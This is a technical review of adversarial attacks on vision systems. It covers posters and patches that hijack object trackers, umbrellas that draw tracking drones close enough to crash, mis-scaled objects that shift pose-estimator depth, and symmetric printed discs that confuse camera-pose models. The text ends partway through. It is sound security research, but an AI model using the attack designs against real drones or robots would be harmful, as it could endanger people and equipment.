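*Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019) presents posters that pull a tracker away from a person walking past. The posters target GOTURN, which crops the same region from the previous and current frames, at twice the width and height of the last known box. A network processes both crops, joins their features and directly outputs the corners of the new box, without correlating the features.

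Wiyatno and Xu used a white-box attack. They rendered scenes containing a poster in a simulator and optimised the poster by expectation over transformation for 1,000 steps, with 20 random scenes per step. The poster measured 2.6 by 2 metres in outdoor scenes. They then measured how much the adversarial poster reduced average overlap compared with a harmless one, where overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. When the reduction was about 0.2, GOTURN usually recovered once the person had passed, but above 0.4 it consistently lost them.

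The most effective goal was to make the predicted box smaller. Posters optimised for this goal, or to increase error in general, had dark striped patches that the tracker locked onto. Posters optimised to enlarge the box had no such patches, and in real-world tests GOTURN eventually found the person again, probably because the larger box still contained them. Varying the people and backgrounds during optimisation made little difference, but the range of camera positions mattered. The attack failed when the poster was half the size.

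In physical tests, Wiyatno and Xu showed the patterns on a 50-inch television indoors and filmed with a small drone. The tracker locked firmly onto the pattern in 57 of 80 runs with the drone stationary, but in only 6 of 18 with the drone following the person. In the moving runs, the drone's momentum often brought the person back into the tracker's view, and motion blur and reflections weakened the pattern. The conditions favoured the attacker because the lighting was constant and the researchers corrected the camera's colours before each test. The screen also emitted its own light, unlike a paper poster.

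### Patches on the target

A poster works only while the target is in front of it. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Single Object Tracking* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead puts the pattern on the target and limits it to 20% of the object's area. Because the tracker takes its template from the first frame, the patch appears in both the template and later frames, and could help the tracker find the target. Random patches raised the overlap score in five of six combinations of tracker and object type.

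Ding and colleagues therefore designed the patch to make the features of the template and the search area differ. The two feature grids have different sizes and the object sits at different places in them, so the attack compares their textures. For each grid, it computes a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is the product of the two channels summed over all positions p:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p)

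This matrix has the same size whatever the size of the grid, and records which features occur together but not where. The patch maximises the average difference between the two matrices over three layers of the network:

maximise over δ: (1/3) Σ_d ‖ G(φ_d(z_δ)) − G(φ_d(x_δ)) ‖

where z_δ and x_δ are the two images with the patch in them. A second term makes the predicted box grow or shrink, and a third keeps the patch smooth enough to survive printing and filming.

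A large texture difference between the two images does not always force their correlation down, although Ding and colleagues argue that it does. If every feature in the search area were three times as strong as in the template, the Gram matrices would differ by a factor of nine, yet the features would still line up perfectly. Their test without the texture term is better evidence that the term strengthens the attack. In shrinking attacks on people, adding it increased the loss in overlap score from 53.7% to 65.1% on one tracker and from 14.5% to 38.8% on the other.

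The researchers optimised each patch on one video and tested it on 19 others showing the same type of object. Across people, cars and bottles, the overlap score fell by 25% to 65%. In a physical test with a patterned bottle, the tracker's box began to include two neighbouring bottles within 0.8 seconds, then grew to fill the frame. Restarting the tracker did not help, because the new template also contained the patch. The physical measurements cover only two videos, with losses of 65.6% for a person and 83.5% for a bottle. For comparison, the researchers used the same videos with the patch painted over in grey, not new footage without it.

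### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked both the tracked box and the action the drone takes based on it. Many camera drones keep their distance from a person by holding the box at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as if the person had walked away.

Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of height s_h, who then opens an umbrella of height s_u. An object of height s at distance d appears f·s/d pixels tall. If the tracker's box covers only a fraction r of the umbrella's height, the drone advances until the box has its original size:

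f · s_u · r / d = f · s_h / d₀, so d = (s_u / s_h) · r · d₀

If the umbrella is as tall as the person, r = 0.25, and the drone starts at 12 metres, it stops at 3 metres. Because r is a ratio of lengths, a box with a quarter of the umbrella's area only halves the distance.

The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches and its camera captures more detail. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated a series of decreasing distances and optimised the pattern for all of them together. The resulting pattern has smaller targets nested inside larger ones. They compared it with an umbrella showing a photograph of the tracked person, which is much like the printed copy that defeats pixel matching. Their score is the share of frames with a small, confident box inside the umbrella, averaged over several thresholds. The photograph scored 36.0% and the optimised pattern 53.6%. With an unfamiliar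 person in an unfamiliar place, these scores fell to 12.6% and 34.0%.

In the closed-loop test, someone carried the drone by hand towards the umbrella from seven starting distances of 6 to 12 metres, stopping when the box regained its original size. For both trackers attacked with the multi-distance pattern, the drone always ended up less than 0.5 metres away, close enough for a crash. Patterns optimised without the simulated approach never brought it that close. In every run, all the patterns brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but that result means less because some runs began inside that range.

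Xie and colleagues also tested the umbrellas on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without access to their software. They report that the drones were captured or crashed as a result. But transfer between the open trackers was weak, averaging 13.1% for patterns made without the simulated approach and 4.0% for those made with it. The patterns made without it resembled a standing person, which may explain why they transferred better.

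The attack also got past defences that look for implausible behaviour. PercepGuard, which checks whether a box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would, raised an alarm for 60.7% of the basic attacks. Giving the target box human proportions reduced this to 2.8%. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate person detector and a body-pose estimator. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of inputs with an ordinary umbrella, so its alarms could not distinguish an attack from normal umbrella use. VisionGuard, which monitors the drone's own motion, missed the attack at every setting tried, though this test used only one simulated attack sequence.

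### Digital attacks and defences in 2026

Attacks from 2026 go back to changing pixels but exploit other parts of the tracker. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) studies drone trackers that save computing time by skipping network layers when a frame looks easy. Each skip depends on whether a score passes a threshold, so a tiny change can switch a whole layer on or off. The attack trains a second network to produce perturbations that reverse these decisions.

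An attack that changed pixel values by at most 0.025 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 6 out of 255, cut the success score of the tracker AVTrack on one benchmark from 65.0 to 8.2. Random noise reduced it only to 61.8. Without the term that reverses the tracker's decisions about which layers to skip, the attack reduced the score to 35.9, so reversing those decisions accounts for much of the damage. LGTrack, which can skip only three layers, still scored 37.6 under attack. The attacked tracker ran at 62.5 frames per second, which is fast enough for live video, whereas U6DA is too slow. The researchers suggest random or gradual switching as defences.

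Cleaning the image may not help a tracker that has already carried errors over from earlier frames. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested simple input filters against attacks on trackers that follow many objects at once. The filters gave one tracker, MOTR, negligible benefit against an attack that altered a single frame, because the tracker's internal record of the objects was already wrong. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) examines a different defence, the Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its past motion. The study's attack floods the tracker with small false boxes.

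### What carries over to pose estimation

When a matcher keeps only the highest-scoring view, a small change in scores can cause a large change in the estimated pose. If the correct view scores 0.81 and a view from behind scores 0.80, a change of just over 0.01 is enough to rotate the estimated pose by 180 degrees. Refining several candidates before choosing one, as WAPR.v2 and the later version of LINEMOD do, makes this error less likely.

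Errors in the first-stage box can also cause errors in the pose. If an attack moves the box onto a poster, the pose estimator has no object to match. A colour-only method that judged distance by the size of the box would make the same mistake as the drone. If an attack halved the box's width and height, an object at 800 mm would appear to be at 1,600 mm. Comparing the image with a rendering of the whole object could expose the error, and so could a depth camera.

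These success rates do not carry over to 6-DOF pose estimation. A wrong bounding box has no rotation error, so the experiments do not measure how far a patch could rotate an object's estimated pose. A tracker also takes its template from the scene, where an attacker can contaminate it. Templates rendered from a stored model avoid this, but any sticker on the real object is then a mismatch from the start. The random patches that helped Ding's trackers would have no counterpart in such templates. Unlike a tracker, an estimator that processes each image separately does not carry a mistake into the next frame.

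The robustness of template-based pose estimation to deliberate attack is largely unmeasured. No published attack appears to target MegaPose, GigaPose, FoundPose or FoundationPose, which are well-known estimators for new objects, and no well-known attack targets LINEMOD's matching. U6DA and *6DAttack* both concern other kinds of estimator.

These methods offer several places to attack. In MegaPose, a network scores each pairing of the image with a rendered view. *GigaPose* (2023) selects among 162 rendered templates and can compute the full pose from a single match between image and template. *FoundPose* (2023) matches small image patches to those of a template using features from a large pretrained vision model, then computes the pose from the resulting 2D–3D pairs. With access to the scoring network, an attacker could look for a pattern δ that favours a wrong view over the right one:

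maximise over δ: s(I_δ, T_wrong) − s(I_δ, T_right)

where I_δ is the image with the pattern in it and s is the matching score. The developers of *MegaPose* (2022) released their trained models, so researchers could run this test with full access to the network. They would also have to check whether the wrong view survives refinement, which has the chance to correct a poor starting pose.

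## Objects that differ from their stored model

An attacker can also mislead a pose estimator without any special pattern, by using an object with the right shape and markings but the wrong size. A copy at 105% scale would look normal to most people. A system with one colour camera would find a pose that fits the image perfectly but puts the object at the wrong distance.

### How a wrong size becomes a wrong distance

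A camera with focal length f, in pixels, records an object of size S at distance z with an image size of

s = fS/z

The estimator measures s in the image, takes S from the stored model and solves for z. Suppose the real object is k times as large as the model. Its image size is then fkS/z, and the estimator finds the distance z′ at which the model would look just as large:

fS/z′ = fkS/z, so z′ = z/k

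An object built 5% too large has k = 1.05. If it stands 800 mm from the camera, the estimator places it at 800/1.05 = 762 mm, which is 38 mm too near.

This wrong pose fits the whole object, not just its outline. A point x on the model corresponds to kx on the enlarged object, so its position relative to the camera is

R(kx) + t = k(Rx + t/k)

Multiplying all three coordinates of a point by k leaves its pixel unchanged, because (f·kX)/(kZ) = fX/Z. If the real object is k times the size of its stored model, the model at rotation R and translation t/k therefore covers the same pixels as the object at R and t. The estimated rotation is right, but the estimated position is shifted along the line of sight. Because this wrong pose has no fitting error, a more accurate estimator would find it more reliably, not correct it.

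The depth error, z(1 − 1/k), depends on the relative difference in size and on the distance from the camera. If a part that should measure 100 mm is 5 mm too large, the error at 800 mm is 38 mm, or 7.6 mm for each extra millimetre. At 200 mm, the error for the same part is only 9.5 mm.

An attacker who knows the model's dimensions and the approximate viewing distance can choose the depth error. To make an object at 800 mm appear 30 mm nearer, they would build it at k = 800/770, or 3.9% too large. An object 5% too small would instead appear at 842 mm. With a camera looking straight down, an oversized object could make the gripper stop too high and close above the object, while an undersized one could make it hit the object or the table. The attacker cannot use size to move the estimate sideways. Rescaling the stored model instead of the object could cause the same errors.

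Information from outside the object's image can expose the error. If the robot knows the height of the table, an object that seems to float 38 mm above it is suspicious. Separate pose estimates from two cameras a distance b apart would also reveal the error, because the estimated positions differ by b(1 − 1/k), or 24 mm for cameras 500 mm apart. The same check works with a single camera on a moving arm, because the object's estimated position drifts as the camera moves.

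### What a depth sensor corrects

A depth sensor measures the distance to the visible surface, which removes most of the 38 mm error. Suppose the stored model is a 100 mm cube and the real cube measures 105 mm. If the estimator places the model's front face on the measured front face, the estimated centre is 2.5 mm too near the sensor and the back face 5 mm too near. The real cube also extends 2.5 mm beyond the model on each side. It would still fit in a gripper with 5 mm of clearance per side, but not in a fixture machined for a 100 mm cube.

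At the correct distance, the rendered model is about 5% smaller than the object in the colour image. A system could treat this disagreement between colour and depth as a warning. If it instead minimises a combined error, its estimate will fall between the distances implied by colour and depth, depending on how much weight each sensor gets.

### How MegaPose fits a model to an image

MegaPose shows where a real estimator uses the size of the stored model. It starts from a detected box around the object and estimates the pose in two stages.

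The coarse stage renders the model in 520 poses. It views the object from 26 points, at the corners, edge midpoints and face centres of an imaginary cube, and turns the camera to four angles at each. MegaPose does this from five random starting orientations, with 104 poses for each. A network compares each rendering with the camera image and scores whether the second stage could correct that pose. The highest-scoring pose goes on to the second stage.

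All these poses need an initial distance, which MegaPose gets from the detected box. It projects the model as if it were 1 metre away and compares the resulting width w₁ and height h₁ with the detected width w and height h:

z₀ = 1 m · ½ (w₁/w + h₁/h)

If an object is 5% larger than its stored model, its bounding box is also 5% too large, so the initial distance estimate is too short before either network has examined the image.

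In the second stage, a network called the refiner renders the model at the current pose and from three other viewpoints. It compares these renderings with the camera image and outputs nine numbers, three to correct the position and six to correct the rotation. One of them is a factor v that updates the distance:

zₙ₊₁ = v · zₙ

MegaPose normally repeats this step five times. On the seven core BOP datasets, the coarse poses alone had an average recall of 16.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Refinement raised this to 54.5 with colour images and 57.2 with colour and depth. But refinement cannot fix a wrong size, because once the rendering is as large as the object in the image, the best value of v is 1 and the estimate stays at 762 mm.

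This error occurred by accident in MegaPose's tests. The YCB-V dataset, a standard benchmark, contains a wooden block whose public 3D model has different dimensions from the real block. *MegaPose* reports that the estimated outlines matched the image, but the estimated positions had consistently large errors.

Other failures came from objects that look similar from different sides. MegaPose sometimes estimated that a plain red bowl was upside down. It also confused the two handles of a pair of scissors, which differ slightly in size. In these cases the coarse stage chose a pose too far from the right one, and the refiner stayed near that wrong pose. The refiner had learned to correct rotation errors with a standard deviation of 15 degrees about each axis, and an upside-down bowl is a much larger error than that.

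Yet MegaPose found the right pose for a glue box and a drill whose models had poor surfaces and unreadable lettering, and for a watering can whose model lacked a hole. *MegaPose* presents these as individual examples and does not measure how often the method succeeds with defective models.

### What models rebuilt from photographs cost

Larger studies have measured this tolerance using models that software built from photographs. Robots often need such models because no accurate design file exists. Burde, Benbihi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of 3D Reconstruction Methods for Object Pose Estimation*, used a camera on a robot arm to take about 480 images of each of the 21 household objects in YCB-V. They reconstructed every object with several methods and gave the reconstructions to MegaPose and FoundationPose in place of the dataset's own models. FoundationPose also renders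 and compares, but it uses depth as well as colour.

Even with the best rebuilt models, a gap of 10–20% in average recall remained. Large objects with matt surfaces lost little accuracy, while small and shiny ones lost the most. Much of the loss seems to come from surface markings. When Burde and colleagues removed the colours and markings from all the models, MegaPose did about as well with the rebuilt shapes as with the originals.

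Size differences may also explain part of the gap. Nine of the objects were newer versions of those in the test images, with different markings and an average size difference of about 4%. The researchers kept the new sizes because such changes often fall below the benchmark's error limits. That reasoning holds for surface position, but a 4% size error gives a colour-only estimator a depth error of just over 30 mm at 800 mm. The gap was smaller for the 12 unchanged objects, where one reconstruction method matched the original models with MegaPose. Because the other nine had changed in both size and markings, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

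The usual measures of reconstruction quality did not predict pose accuracy well. They are how much of the true surface the rebuilt model covers and how close its points lie to that surface. By these measures, the method Nerfacto produced worse shapes than MonoSDF, but the resulting poses were equally good. Another method, RealityCapture, was about as accurate as BakedSDF in shape but gave slightly worse poses. Of two rebuilt bowls with parts missing, one scored 38, as high as the original model, and the other scored 15. The researchers suggest that a model can be incomplete as long as it includes the parts that determine the pose, such as the bowl's outer edge.

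This study also includes the wooden block, and here the rebuilt models did better than the original, with an average recall of 39 compared with 27, even though one of them had the wrong surface markings. The likely reason is that the models rebuilt by software from photographs of a real block matched its size better than the faulty public model did.

SurfEmb, a dense coordinate method, was similarly tolerant, and its recall depended far more on the training images than on the choice of model. In *NeuSurfEmb*, Milano, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained it with rebuilt models of eight objects from LINEMOD Occlusion. With photorealistic training images, average recall was 0.646 for the rebuilt models and 0.656 for the originals. With training images generated from the rebuilt models, the scores were 0.570 and 0.568.

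For five of the eight objects, the rebuilt surface was within about 1 mm of the original on average. The other three rebuilt models lacked partial holes or parts that the camera had never seen, such as the underside of an egg box. Milano and colleagues also trained with the rebuilt models and then used the originals to compute the pose. The hole puncher was another case in which a geometrically more accurate model gave worse poses, with its score falling from 0.695 to 0.438 after the switch. The network had learned to match pixels to the rebuilt surface, so its predictions may no longer have agreed with the model used for fitting.

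More recent software can predict a complete mesh from a single photograph. *STORM* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used one such network, SAM3D, and tested its meshes with FoundationPose on YCB-V, using a score based on BOP's visible-surface measure. The predicted meshes scored 60.72 after they were aligned to the dataset's own models in size, rotation and position, and 22.19 without that alignment. The dataset's own models scored 60.97.

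That drop reflects more than size. The benchmark expects poses in the original model's frame, so a mesh with a different origin or orientation gets a low score even if the robot could use it. Deng and colleagues argue that a robot needs only a mesh with a consistent frame of its own, not the alignment. This is true for rotation and origin, since an engineer can define the grasp in the new frame, but the gripper moves in real millimetres, so the mesh must also be the right size. Without the original model, the robot would need another source for the object's size, such as a depth sensor or a ruler.

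### Random defects and chosen ones

Estimators tolerate random defects partly because errors in different places cancel. Suppose an estimator fits a model to 1,000 surface points, each with an independent error of 1 mm in a given direction. The error in the fitted position is then about

1 mm / √1000 ≈ 0.03 mm

If every point has the same 1 mm error in the same direction, the errors don't cancel and the estimated position is off by the full 1 mm. With a single colour camera, an error in size does even more harm because the resulting position error grows in proportion to the viewing distance.

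Two models of a ball 100 mm across can have the same average surface error of 2.5 mm but lead to different distance estimates. Suppose one is finely bumpy, with half its surface 2.5 mm too low and half 2.5 mm too high, while the other is smooth but 105 mm across, so its whole surface is 2.5 mm too high. Both score 100% on a measure that counts the points within 5 mm of the true surface. The bumpy model should still give nearly the right distance because its overall size is roughly right, but a pose estimator using the smooth model would place a real ball at 840 mm when it is at 800 mm.

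The studies of rebuilt models are therefore weak evidence about resistance to an attacker. The defects in those models came from camera noise, reflections and hidden surfaces, and mostly varied from place to place. An attacker can choose a defect that affects the whole fit, such as a change of scale, or alter the one detail that distinguishes two views, such as the larger handle on a pair of scissors. A model with either defect can pass a check of its average quality. Checking a few important dimensions separately would catch a change of scale much more directly.

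### Which pose errors spoil a grasp

The effect of a 38 mm depth error depends on what the robot does next. Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, tested this in simulation with the 21 YCB-V objects and nine common grippers. For each object and gripper pair, they sampled 5,000 grasps in which the fingers press on opposite sides of the object, and tried each grasp with the object's position known exactly.

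They then used poses that MegaPose and FoundationPose had estimated from real test images. The simulated gripper moved to grasp the object at its estimated pose, while the object stayed at its true pose. After the fingers closed, the simulator switched on gravity to test whether the grip held. The analysis of pose errors covered almost 18.9 million simulated grasps.

The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a collision, the gripper hits the object on its way in. In a "no contact" failure, the fingers close without touching the object, usually because the estimated position is far off. In a slip, the fingers touch the object but lose it during the lift. Of the grasps that worked with the exact pose, 89.9% still worked with FoundationPose's estimates and 59.4% with MegaPose's. MegaPose had many more slips and "no contact" failures. If MegaPose ran on colour images alone, as in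 the group's 2024 study, poor depth estimates could explain much of this difference.

Errors measured in three dimensions predicted success well, with the success rate falling as ADD, the largest surface distance or the plain position error rose. The largest distance in the image was a poor predictor because the depth error caused by a mis-sized object barely moves points in the image. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 100 mm to the side of the camera's central axis appears 75 pixels from the image centre at a distance of 800 mm and 78.7 pixels from it at 762 mm. This 38 mm depth error is large enough to make the gripper miss, but it moves the point by less than 4 pixels.

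Rotation error was also a poor predictor, but this result needs more caution because YCB-V contains many cans, bowls and other round objects, and turning a can about its own axis does not affect most grasps. Rotation matters much more for a long part that the robot has to grip at one end.

Burde and colleagues also planned grasps on rebuilt models and tried them on the original shapes. Flawed meshes yielded far fewer usable grasps, mainly because the gripper collided with the object. When enough grasps remained, the success rate with FoundationPose was only slightly lower than with grasps planned on the original models. However, the success rate is calculated only from grasps that work when the pose is exactly right. It leaves out grasps that fail purely because of the object's shape, so it would miss much of the damage from the deliberately deformed shapes covered later.

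The benchmark ran entirely in simulation, with free-floating objects and no table or neighbouring items. A real gripper's fingers may push an object into alignment as they close, or knock it over. The researchers leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

### Tolerances measured on a real robot

*Object Pose Estimation in Robotics Revisited* (Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study, did use a physical robot, though for fewer tasks. The arm's tasks were to install three engine parts and drop a metal faceplate into a container. The researchers shifted and turned the gripper by random amounts before each attempt. The robot then checked the result automatically, using markers on the parts and its force measurements. It made about 1,100 attempts a day, and the researchers collected about 3,300 valid ones per task.

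From these attempts they estimated the probability of success for any pose error θ. Let θᵢ be the error in attempt i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimate is a weighted average:

p(θ) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(θᵢ − θ) / Σᵢ K(θᵢ − θ)

The weight K is large when θᵢ is close to θ and small when it is far away. If only two attempts are nearby, a success with weight 0.9 and a failure with weight 0.3, the estimated probability is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Hietanen and colleagues checked the method by repeating the tasks ten times at chosen errors, and the success rates matched the estimates well. Other researchers can use these probabilities to judge a pose estimator without the robot.

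The tolerances varied greatly between tasks and directions. The table gives the errors beyond which two of the tasks always failed. The axes belong to each object's own frame.

| Error | First motor cap | Faceplate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shift along x | ±9 mm | −6.5 to 8.5 mm |
| Shift along y | ±1 mm | ±21 mm |
| Shift along z | −1 to 5 mm | −12 to 17 mm |
| Turn about x | ±6.3° | ±15° |
| Turn about y | ±0.5° | ±15° |
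| Turn about z | ±0.5° | ±15° |

A 38 mm error exceeds all of these position limits. Much smaller changes in size would be enough to reach the limits for precise work. If a colour camera looked along the motor cap's y axis from 800 mm away, a part 0.13% too large would shift the estimate by 1 mm. For a part 100 mm across, that size difference is about 0.13 mm, which could be within ordinary manufacturing variation. The faceplate, viewed along its y axis, would need to be about 2.7% too large to reach the 21 mm limit.

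Hietanen and colleagues found that ADD predicted success poorly. Assembly of the motor cap can succeed with a 5 mm shift along x but always fails with a 2 mm shift along y, even though the second shift has a smaller ADD. ADD predicted success well in the simulated benchmark, but that benchmark averaged over many objects, grippers and grasps, which smooths out the differences between directions. ADD can therefore show which of two estimators is generally better for grasping, but not whether a particular assembly step will work.

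A robot can use such tolerances to decide whether to act. Naik, Iversen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty*, replaced the thousands of physical attempts with simulations run in advance, which record the set A of pose errors that a planned action can tolerate. When the robot sees the object, a pose estimator supplies a probability for each possible error ε, and the robot adds up the probabilities of the tolerable ones:

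P(success) = Σ_{ε∈A} P(ε)

If the total is too low, the robot can wait or look again. In tests on two mobile manipulation tasks, this approach led to more successes and fewer failures than simpler confidence measures. The calculation works well for a bowl whose rotation about its own axis is uncertain, because a grasp from above can succeed despite that uncertainty.

Calculating a grasp's chance of success from pose probabilities would not protect the robot from an object whose size differs from its stored model. If the probabilities come from a single colour image and the wrong stored model, they will cluster around 762 mm when the object is at 800 mm. The robot would then calculate a high chance of success for a grasp that will miss.

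## Symmetric patterns that make different views look alike

Even an exact stored model does not guarantee a unique pose, because some objects look the same in several orientations. *On Object Symmetries and 6D Pose Estimation from Images* (2019) defines an object's symmetries as the rigid motions that leave its appearance unchanged. Suppose that S, a turn of 360/N degrees about an axis through the model's origin, is such a motion. Then the N poses

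(R, t), (RS, t), (RS², t), …, (RSᴺ⁻¹, t)

all produce the same image, and no estimator can tell from that image which one is true.

### From a hexagonal nut to a mug

An unmarked hexagonal nut seen along its axis looks the same in six rotations (N = 6), so a uniform guess among them is right one time in six. The possible errors are 0, 60, 120, 180, 120 and 60 degrees, which average 90 degrees. A wrench fits the nut equally well in all six rotations, and all six count as correct under symmetry-aware measures such as ADD-S. The error matters if the nut has a notch on its underside that must line up with another part.

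A network trained to regress the pose of a symmetric object can learn to average the correct answers, and a dense coordinate network may do the same. If the six correct angles for a hexagonal nut are 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, their average is 150 degrees, halfway between two correct answers, so the predicted nut has corners where the real one has flat sides.

One remedy is a convention that always picks the same answer, such as the angle between 0 and 60 degrees. *A Geometry-Driven, Framework-Agnostic Optimization for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) derives such conventions from an object's principal axes of inertia, though its method cannot reduce the symmetries of an octahedron or a dodecahedron to a single pose. A convention can also make labels jump. Nuts at 59 and 61 degrees look almost identical but would be labeled 59 and 1.

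A fixed convention does not help when the ambiguity depends on the viewpoint. A mug has only one correct rotation, but its handle may be out of view. Suppose the mug is 80 mm wide, its handle sticks out 30 mm, and a distant camera views it from the side. If the handle points φ degrees away from straight behind the mug, its tip lies 70 sin φ mm to the side of the centre. The mug hides it as long as

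70 sin φ < 40, so φ < 35°

The handle could therefore point anywhere within a range of about 70 degrees. If the robot uses the middle of that range, the tip of the handle may be 42 mm from its estimated position. An attacker can cause this error just by turning the handle away from the camera or hiding it behind another object.

In one experiment in *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022), 82% of the estimates for a mug agreed with the visible depth points, but the pose scores stayed low because some of those estimates were for views where the handle was hidden. The number of possible poses can also change from one image to the next. *Corr2Distrib* (2025) shows three views of the same T-LESS part, where one is compatible with a single rotation, another with six, and the third with a continuous range.

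### A disc of repeated segments

*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* creates this kind of ambiguity with a printed disc placed under an object. The disc consists of 12 identical wedges, so it looks the same after every turn of 30 degrees. The attack targets models that estimate where several cameras were when they photographed the same scene, rather than the pose of a known object. With only a few photographs, these models rely heavily on the background, which often fills most of each image.

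Suppose two cameras at the same height and distance are 72 degrees apart around the disc. The pattern repeats every 30 degrees and 72 = 2 · 30 + 12, so the disc alone would look the same if they were 12 degrees apart. Twelve relative rotations fit the pattern equally well, but only one is correct. The object and the rest of the room still show the true angle, so the attack works only if the model gives the disc more weight than it gives them.

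A disc made from an ordinary tabletop texture already has this symmetry and requires no access to any model. To strengthen the effect, the researchers optimised the segment against DUSt3R, a network that takes two images and predicts a 3D point for every pixel, with both sets of points in the first camera's coordinate frame. A separate alignment step then merges the predictions from many image pairs and computes the camera poses.

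That alignment step is iterative and hard to differentiate, so the attack works on the predicted points instead. For coordinate i (x, y or z), it splits the image of the disc along a line l through its centre and computes δᵢ(l), the difference between the average coordinate values on the two sides. A second line l′ at right angles gives δᵢ(l′). If u and u′ are unit vectors perpendicular to the two lines, then

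τᵢ = δᵢ(l) · u + δᵢ(l′) · u′

points in the direction in which the coordinate increases across the image. The attack averages τᵢ over three such pairs of lines, because the object may cover part of the disc. It then maximises the projected orientation consistency loss for views a and b:

L = Σᵢ (τᵢᵃ · τᵢᵇ) / (‖τᵢᵃ‖ ‖τᵢᵇ‖)

When two cameras are on opposite sides of a table, points far from the first camera appear near the top of its image but near the bottom of the second camera's image. Depth therefore increases in opposite directions in the two images, as do the other two coordinates, so L = −3. If the attack raises L to 3, each coordinate increases in the same direction in both images, as if the cameras had the same orientation.

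The loss mainly affects the angle around the disc. Two cameras that differ only in distance or elevation already have matching directions, so the loss has almost no effect on them. The disc would also differ in apparent size or shape between those positions, which a flat pattern cannot easily hide.

The researchers optimised the segment by applying expectation over transformation to a background. At each of about 20,000 steps, they rendered a random object on the disc from two viewpoints, with varied lighting, scale and image noise, then updated the segment with a gradient-sign step of 1/255 of the colour range. Every 500 steps, they restricted the colours to those a printer can produce.

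### Results on rendered and printed discs

The digital test used 25 new objects in 10 new environments, with five images per scene. With the plain tabletop texture, DUSt3R estimated the relative rotation of 97% of camera pairs to within 15 degrees. Cutting the same texture into repeated segments reduced this to 46%, and the optimised disc reduced it to 22%.

Symmetry accounts for much of the attack's effect. When the researchers optimised a whole disc without repeated segments, 59% of pairs remained correct, and the pattern still developed a rough six-fold symmetry. They also made kaleidoscopic discs from ten natural textures. The most effective, a grey ceramic tile, left 31% of pairs correct. On a stricter score that averages accuracy over error limits up to 30 degrees, it scored 0.10, close to the optimised symmetric disc's 0.08. An attacker could therefore reduce DUSt3R's accuracy nearly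 as much by trying a few textures, without computing any gradients.

For the physical test, the researchers printed discs with a radius of 15 or 20 cm and placed 24 objects on them, one at a time. Five cameras spaced evenly around the disc photographed each object from 20 to 50 cm away. The table shows the percentage of camera pairs with a relative rotation error below 15 degrees. Only DUSt3R was a white-box target.

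| Model | Plain texture | Repeated segments | Optimised segments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DUSt3R | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| MASt3R | 99 | 45 | 6 |
| Ray Diffusion | 79 | 29 | 6 |
| Ray Regression | 79 | 27 | 10 |
| PoseDiffusion | 64 | 19 | 14 |
| RelPose++ | 57 | 30 | 20 |

The printed attack did better than its digital version, which is unusual, but part of the difference comes from the camera positions. In the digital test, the cameras were placed at random angles around the disc, so about 8% of pairs (30/360) were within 15 degrees of each other by chance. Those pairs would count as correct even if the model gave every camera the same orientation. With five evenly spaced cameras, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so no pair is within 15 degrees.

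The disc misled all five black-box models, but not always in the intended way. The researchers also scored how similar the estimated orientations were, with 1 meaning identical. The optimised disc raised this score from 0.62 to 0.94 for DUSt3R and to 0.86 for MASt3R, which, like DUSt3R, predicts a 3D point for each pixel. For the other four models, the score reached only 0.65 to 0.69. Their estimates were mostly wrong, but the predicted cameras did not converge on a single direction as DUSt3R's did.

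COLMAP, a conventional program that matches points between photographs, failed even with the plain texture, because five images are too few for it. It returned a pose for only 58.5% of the images, and nearly all the relative rotations were wrong. With the optimised disc, it returned a pose for 97.3% of the images, but the rotations were still wrong. The repeated pattern produced many matches that agreed with one another, so a robot that took a high match count as a sign of success would have accepted these poses.

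The attack needs a large part of the image. The researchers argue that a small patch has little influence on distant parts of the image in this task, so they made the disc fill much of each photograph. They also tested scenes with several objects or an off-centre disc, but report these only as example pictures.

Newer models have overtaken DUSt3R. According to *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025), DA3 now leads on camera pose, ahead of VGGT. The disc experiments tested neither model. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) attacks VGGT by altering image pixels rather than placing a pattern in the scene.

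### When camera pose gives object pose

Camera pose and object pose are interchangeable as long as the object stays fixed to its background. If a robot knows the object's pose relative to camera a, it can compute the pose relative to camera b:

T(b ← object) = T(b ← a) · T(a ← object)

An error in the relative camera pose T(b ← a) then becomes an error in the object's pose. If the cameras are 72 degrees apart and the model gives them the same orientation, the object's estimated rotation is wrong by 72 degrees. The same is true for one fixed camera above a turntable if the disc turns with the object.

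The equivalence no longer holds when the object moves on its own. If someone turns a mug 90 degrees on a stationary disc, the mug's pose changes but the camera's does not. Estimators such as MegaPose also fit a model to a cropped image of the object, which contains little of the disc, so the results above are almost no evidence of how well they would resist the disc. If the camera is on a robot arm, the arm's joint sensors add protection by measuring how far the camera has moved, so an estimate of no rotation after a 72-degree move would be clearly wrong.

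Printing repeated segments on the object itself would attack object pose more directly. For example, a round lid might have a logo that shows which way it faces. If a sticker with 12 identical segments covered the whole top, the stored texture would match equally poorly at 12 rotations. The kaleidoscopic experiments did not test this.

### Returning every pose that fits

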